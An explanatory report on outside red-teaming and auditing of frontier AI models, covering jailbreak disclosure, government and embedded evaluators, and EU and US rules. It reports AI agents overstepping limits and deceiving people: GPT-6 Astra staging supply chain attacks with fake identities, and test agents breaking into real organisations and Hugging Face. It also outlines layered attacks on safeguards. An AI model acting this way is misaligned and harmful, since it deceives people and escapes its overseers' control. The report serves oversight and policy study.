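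Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Both have reported jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release, and says that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are and decide on their own when to fix them. He and Barton-Cooper welcome the draft scale, but they want testers to be able to appeal to an independent expert when a developer grades reports about its own models. They say that if the company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.

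Four days before Anthropic announced its plan for a scale, CNAS proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, set up a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate it and decide on a response. CNAS's four rating axes are similar to Anthropic's, but one, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work only in a single exchange from those that work throughout a long agent task.

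A government judge would have no product to protect and could have answered the question about harder code by running the tests itself. But the government had its own interests in the Fable 5 case, since it was already in a dispute with Anthropic and some of its security officials wanted export controls before they had seen any jailbreak. CNAS's proposal would therefore work better if the government had to publish at least an outline of its reasons, so that outsiders could compare them with the test results.

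Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, would prefer that the scale be maintained by an industry standards body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks. It compares a scale run by AI developers to one run by software vendors for rating their own flaws. Its author helped found OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so he has a stake in this proposal, though Anthropic is also a founding member of that project.

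His other criticism comes from experience with CVSS, the severity scale for ordinary software. He argues that an organisation can learn little about its own risk from CVSS scores, because they leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and what the affected system can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's scale rates the technique, so each customer would still have to work out how much risk the technique poses to its own product.

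In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### A way to report jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks, by contrast, doesn't let testers disclose anything outside it without permission, which is a problem when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models.

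The new programme covers only hacking and doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made it more open than its biology programme because of outside pressure after the suspension, not because hacking is less dangerous. Anthropic also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which should help it respond sooner to reports like Amazon's, but it will still review the reports itself.

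## Giving outsiders more than an API

Outside testers can get some of the developer's access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, were testing unreleased models with such access in 2024. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let private evaluators work inside their companies as well.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version in July 2025.

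The team found two new conventional software flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working with and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The team at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, probably because there was specific code to correct.

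A software tester might have stopped when the two flaws looked harmless, and a specialist in prompt injection might never have found them. The case is good evidence for combining the two skills. It is weaker evidence for inside access, because CAISI attacked the released product and OpenAI mentions no access to weights, activations or source code. OpenAI might have rejected the same attack from an ordinary outsider under the 50% threshold in its later Safety Bug Bounty.

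### The access that helped the UK institute

AISI got a good deal more. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards that were meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on the classifiers that protect Claude. Between them, the two companies supplied five kinds of help that a customer doesn't get:

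| Extra access | Use to a tester |
|---|---|
| Versions with some or all safeguards off | She can attack one layer of defence at a time |
| Live classifier scores | She can see whether a blocked attempt came closer to passing |
| The written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | She can see why a monitor flagged an attempt |
| Internal policies, designs and lists of known flaws | She knows what the developer forbids and where to look |
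| No account bans | She can keep trying after the system has flagged her |

Only the classifier scores and the monitors' reasoning come from inside the system, and neither requires the model's weights. Switching layers off may save testers the most effort. Suppose a request has to get past refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and a new attack idea has a 10% chance of beating each. An idea then beats the whole system with probability 0.1³, or once in 1,000 attempts, and the tester can't tell from a failure which layer stopped it. A tester who can isolate the layers needs about ten attempts for each, or 30 in all. She still has to combine what she has learned into one attack that beats all three, which may take many more attempts. Anthropic reports that its testers worked in this order, starting with unprotected models and refining their attacks as it added defences.

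The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some concerned configuration gaps in the product that could let harmful material pass in or out unmoderated. At Anthropic, the government testers found that false annotations in a text could get it past early classifiers, and they built a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. AISI counted dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity work with the two companies.

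Neither company says how many hours the testers spent or what they would have found with an ordinary account, so readers can't tell how much each kind of access contributed. Both companies also had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. But OpenAI admits that its help led testers to some failures that an ordinary attacker would have had much more trouble reaching. By the end of the work, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user before he finished, though an attacker could spread his attempts over many accounts. A finding made with extra access therefore needs a second test, from an ordinary account with every safeguard on, before anyone can say how urgent it is.

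### From minutes to hours

AISI also measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

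The gain applies only to the best-protected models and to certain categories of malicious request, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of the figure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, the same model takes about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harms. This 30-fold difference within a single model is almost as large as the difference between generations.

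More recent jailbreaks have still taken hours, at least for single exchanges. In May 2026 The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. CNAS reported that AISI's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 took hours for single exchanges and days for longer agent tasks. These times suggest that strong protection has spread from biology to hacking, but they don't form a trend, because the models, the companies and probably the standard for success all differ.

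Hours are also becoming a poor measure. AISI's fully automated attack of February 2026 can run overnight, and The New York Times watched the red team wear down another model with thousands of machine-generated prompts. A developer could better judge how far a real attacker would get by looking at the number of attempts, their cost and the number of warnings they set off.

### What a test with the safeguards off measures

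Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack systems that nobody had told it to attack. AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the classifiers meant to block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

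AISI's figure of 29.2% describes a model in a configuration that OpenAI doesn't sell, so it doesn't yet show a vulnerability in the deployed product. Estimating how often a customer's agent would do the same also requires knowing how often the classifiers miss such attacks, which only a test with the classifiers on can measure. If customers' tasks were like those in AISI's test and the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks, the rate would be 29.2% × 0.05, or about 1.5%. If they stopped half, it would be almost 15%.

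The comparison is still useful. AISI tested the three models without their classifiers, so the comparison shows a change in the models themselves that good classifiers would have hidden. It also shows OpenAI how much now depends on those classifiers. A gap in the classifiers does little harm when a model never attempts such attacks, but it could be serious with Astra.

The simulation adds uncertainty, because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of one. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor might have said no. Astra sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

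### Proposals for deeper access

Government testers got their access through voluntary agreements. Several researchers have tried to set out what access outsiders should get in general. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They want outside evaluators to examine a model's activations, gradients and training data, and they focus on how to allow this without letting anyone steal the model. They preferred tests at the developer's own site but considered them unfeasible at the time, so they propose remote testing through tools such as secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer where a program can run on data that the computer's operator can't read.

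Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

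AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 comes closest to AL2. The fit is imperfect because the testers got a lot of information but very little access to the models' internals, whereas both increase together from one level to the next.

Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for all developers of leading models, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically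 and organisationally out of reach for now.

The same test can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose a developer gives a tester all of a model's weights and tells her that customers use this version. She has white-box access, but if she can't check that the weights match the deployed product, her conclusions about the product still depend on the developer's word. A second tester might see only the model's outputs but have access to deployment records and be free to interview staff. She would know less about the model but more about whether the company had tested the right one. Depth of access probably matters more for finding vulnerabilities, but the assurance level is more useful for checking a developer's claim that it has searched thoroughly.

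Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically once one no longer holds. This suits AI products because a developer can retrain a classifier or change a hidden instruction within days of a test.

### Embedded evaluators

On-site testing became feasible sooner than Tlaie and Farrell might have expected. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

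Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty doesn't meet.

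On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

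This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's record gives some reason to expect that it will use its freedom. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risks, METR worked from unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. In May 2026 it reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected, among other things, to a survey with too small a sample. METR also reports that in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Customers can't reach those systems,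 so an outsider with only API access couldn't have found the flaws.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
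| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a broader test of the monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

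Goodfire's work seems to bring outsiders closer to white-box testing of a closed model than anything Charnock and colleagues found in January. Mowshowitz points out that it also resembles a research contract more than an independent audit.

He welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, they can talk only to some of its staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord of late September, which the leading developers signed. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI had recently fired all three, so they have a grievance as well as inside knowledge. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive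 information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

These evaluators mostly examine models during training and internal use, so they won't replace people who look for jailbreaks in the finished product. But they could assess how hard the developer's own team is searching, which bounty hunters and competitions can't do. METR's remit at Anthropic would seem to allow this, because it covers the company's practices. At OpenAI, Transluce comes closest, because it will judge what the company's tests cover and miss, though only for alignment tests.

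### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Deeper access could let someone steal the model. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations could expose it to government spies and dishonest testers. Limiting how much data testers can take away would protect the weights fairly well. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of two terabytes. If a tester can run any procedure on the developer's servers but can take away only one gigabyte of results a day, she would need 2,000 days, or more than five years, to copy the weights. A gigabyte a day is plenty for success rates, transcripts and summaries of activations.

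A limit on volume doesn't protect secrets that a tester can remember, such as the model's size or a way to get past a classifier. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. They suggest that companies borrow practices from other industries by giving auditors accounts that expire automatically, restricting each auditor to the information they need, logging every file auditors open, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room.

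Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two stricter measures raised in the companies' talks with evaluators. Staff would watch the embedded teams at work, and evaluators couldn't work at more than one company at a time. But an employee may be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare its practices with a rival's.

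The harder problem is that how a developer trained a model may be both its most valuable trade secret and the explanation for a flaw. As of 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic's terms with METR are a reasonable compromise, because readers can at least learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks it should have been left out. At OpenAI, Apollo may likewise explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But readers still have to trust the evaluator about how much the missing part matters.

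### Too few people

Few people can attack a model, understand its training and also judge a company's security, and AI companies compete to hire them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and notes that large banks, to which Anthropic compares itself, have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

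Six evaluators can still accomplish a lot if they choose what to examine. Suppose a company has 200 internal test reports, 20 of which understate a problem, and the evaluators read 20 at random. The chance that they read at least one of the bad reports is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and one is enough to prompt a closer look. This works only if the company hands over all the reports and doesn't know in advance which ones the evaluators will choose. It also works much better for checking a developer's testing than for replacing it, because reading a sample of documents doesn't uncover a rare jailbreak.

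Governments and companies could also use scarce specialists more carefully. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams find subtle flaws that take deep knowledge of the system, so the experts needn't look for what a crowd can find. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia for audits that none of them could staff alone. They also want an accreditation system, which would help developers tell whether a new evaluator is competent. CNBC found no settled answer to who should pay for all this.

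### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, outside tests harmed or endangered people who were not involved in them. The best documented case comes from AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

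Seventeen of the actions came from nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). These rates aren't reliable for either model because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

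AISI blames several of its own decisions. It hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, it had no live monitoring designed for the test, and a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees, since it says it had judged the risk acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

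Another outside tester, the company Irregular, had meant to keep its agents off the internet. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment connected them. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into that site through a basic weakness, then found and used its login details. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar failure the same month, in which a misconfigured third-party environment let Claude models into the systems of three organisations.

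Developers can be careless too. The most serious incident of that July began inside OpenAI, when agents broke out of one of its internal evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The danger comes from giving capable agents hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, whoever runs the test. But each additional tester adds another set-up that someone can get wrong. If each set-up independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak among ten would be about 18%.

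Testers can reduce the danger without giving up their access. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra two months later, it looked for the same behaviour in a closed simulation, which made the test somewhat less realistic. On 1 October AISI reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Outside tests could also run on the developer's own isolated servers, so that only one environment needs securing. But the developer could then watch every test as it happened, and the testers would depend on the developer even more.

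### Access that the developer can withdraw

After the incident, Anthropic told Axios that it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). It then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. The pause was sensible, since tests had reached real systems, but it also meant that the company whose model had behaved worst in AISI's tests decided when outsiders could resume some of their tests.

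In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the British government. Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organisations, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions. No public evidence connects the decision to the incident or to AISI's findings. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, runs on the same underlying model, so AISI could attack it like any other customer, but only after launch.

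OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack shows a milder form of dependence. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. The investigators praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting their report, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

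Brundage and colleagues would reduce this pressure by making evaluators disclose their financial ties, requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. Those rules would address financial and career incentives, but they wouldn't require developers to give anyone access. An evaluator who depends on an invitation would still have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asked her to be.

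## What laws and official agreements require

Outside testers have mostly needed a developer's permission for any access beyond an ordinary account. The European Union has gone furthest towards changing that. Its AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models by attacking them, and it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to those models. American rules rely more on published safety plans and hired auditors.

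### The EU duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers must make sure this testing is done, but the article doesn't specify who must do it. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

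The duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from unusually capable models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the duty would cover only about five to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. A company that only builds a product on a rented model generally doesn't have this duty.

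What developers must address also depends on the kind of flaw. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon clearly belongs on the list, but a planted email that makes an assistant forward one customer's letters may not.

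A developer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. If the developer in the earlier example had saved €300,000 instead of $300,000 by skipping a search, a one in 2,000 chance of that maximum fine would, on average, have cancelled the saving. Actual fines will probably be much lower, and the money doesn't go to the people the flaw has hurt.

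### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement to bring in outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, explains that the Code is voluntary. But under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code.

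The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders "in addition to internal model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators get. A second set of evaluators gets access after release, and the Commission has a separate power under the AI Act.

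| Route | Who gets access | To what | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, before release | Qualified outside evaluators | "Adequate" access, for example to activations, gradients, reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards | Not needed if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if reasonable efforts turn up no evaluator |
| Code, after release | Evaluators the developer selects from applicants | The most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available | Not needed if the model is similarly safe or safer |
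| Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Whatever suits the purpose of the evaluation | Only if other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |

Developers have considerable discretion over what counts as "adequate." Gradients and activations are only examples of what an evaluator might get before release, so a company could argue that a black-box test was adequate for its model. The exception for comparably safe models is reasonable for a minor update, but retraining can introduce a flaw that the older model didn't have.

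The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is harder to police. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface wanted the Code to require outside assessment unless a company searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. With a fixed period, everyone would have known when a company had looked long enough, and new testing organisations would have been sure of having customers.

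The Code gives evaluators who test models after release something close to a safe harbour. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over testing or publication, which presumably rules out account bans as well as lawsuits. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI has announced no such limit on publication delays for its biology bounty.

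These promises cover only evaluators whom the developer has selected, not outsiders who find a jailbreak through their own accounts. The developer must publish its criteria for judging applications. The Code mentions bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of how a company might monitor its model after release, so a signatory can choose other methods.

Under the Code, a signatory also sends the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report covers how the signatory trained the model, the standing instructions the model receives, its test results, and the access given to internal and external evaluators. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 5% of the outputs in a test were harmful, five random samples would include a harmful one only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples,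 and would usually need to in order to see a harmful output.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office request access to a model through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Developers that refuse can be fined. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives, and it may start with a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests.

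The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission request access that includes the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can request any access the developer's employees have, and may ask for more. On paper, this is more access than Anthropic gave METR, which did not receive details of the model's architecture. Developers must also avoid technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, which should rule out the low rate limits of a commercial account.

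The Commission can have the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the result, because a developer that could watch the tests might learn which attacks to train against before the evaluation ended. Switching off the logging also removes a record that could show whether an evaluator had misused the model. The appointed experts must therefore maintain their own security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

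Finding those experts may be difficult. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The four groups now working inside OpenAI all have such contracts. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such groups, but the Commission will often have to question the independence of the people with the most experience of testing leading models.

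Even with good experts, this power allows for investigations but does not provide a routine search for vulnerabilities. An investigation could confirm that a developer's tests were poor, or settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where nobody publicly ran the test on harder code that would have decided the matter.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions later that month. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI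 Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he is a lawyer who represents AI developers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the Act requires developers to use external experts to test a very capable model (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her claim goes further than the wording of Article 55. The explicit requirement is in the Code, which has exceptions and binds only companies that have signed it. If a developer outside the Code relied entirely on its own red team, the Commission would have to argue that internal testing alone wasn't enough to comply, and no court has decided whether it is.

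The Commission then turned to the tests in which agents had broken into real organisations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

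It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. On their reading, a developer could run a dangerous internal red-teaming test without answering to the AI Office for how it contained the test.

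Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could slip to January 2027. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It has not announced any fine under these powers or any model evaluation under Article 92.

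The Commission may not be ready to carry one out. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as the UK AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring. They pointed out that the British institute had attracted leading specialists without any regulation to enforce. The Commission has stronger legal powers than the institute, but the institute has published much more evidence that it can break a model's safeguards.

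### American orders, accords and state laws

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which collects reports and passes them to those who can act on them. If it accepted jailbreaks as well as ordinary software flaws, it could serve as the common reporting office that Longpre and his co-authors want. But it is useful only after somebody has found a flaw, and it wouldn't by itself make anyone look for one.

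The White House accord of 29 September provides for an outside auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that turns an auditor away faces no fine under it, and the auditor has no legal right to access. A company can also negotiate what outside evaluators examine, as OpenAI did with the four it counts towards the accord.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't give outside testers a right to enter the company or use its models. A developer that does a poor job of looking for vulnerabilities but describes its methods truthfully may face little risk of a penalty, at least until something goes wrong.

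Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the state should certify AI systems. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so victims could have lost compensation because of a certifier's mistakes. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Registration could help a developer or a regulator choose an auditor, but it wouldn't require developers to let anyone inspect their models.

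### An audit is not a search

An auditor of procedures checks whether a company did what it promised or what a standard requires, while a red team tries to break the model. Suppose a company promises 500 hours of red-teaming before each release, and the auditor confirms those hours by reading the logs and interviewing the testers. If universal jailbreaks turn up once in 3,700 hours on average, as in Anthropic's public challenge, 500 hours of testing would find one only about 13% of the time. The audit would be accurate, but a persistent attacker could still find the model easy to break.

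A company may also follow excellent procedures and still miss a flaw that an outsider finds on the first day. A jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a company broke its promises, and passing an audit does little to show that its model can't be jailbroken.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems, with access to model internals, training processes and staff. They argue that testing single models is not enough, because harm can also come from poor decisions or from systems the public never uses. They fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise", and propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. If a law requires an annual audit but doesn't require auditors to attack the model, the audit will probably be a document review, which costs less than attacking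 a system for weeks.

### When software law reaches a hosted model

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to network-connected software and devices sold in Europe. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must regularly test the security of their products, fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide a contact address for reporting them and have a coordinated disclosure policy. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. Manufacturers that break the main security rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets market regulators demand internal documents but doesn't give outside testers that power.

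This law generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because it mostly leaves pure online services to other rules. It does cover downloaded apps and browsers, which count as products, along with remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work. The law therefore seems to cover OpenAI's hosted model as part of its Atlas browser. If a small company sells an app that calls another developer's model, the law covers the app, but the model probably doesn't count as the small company's own remote processing.

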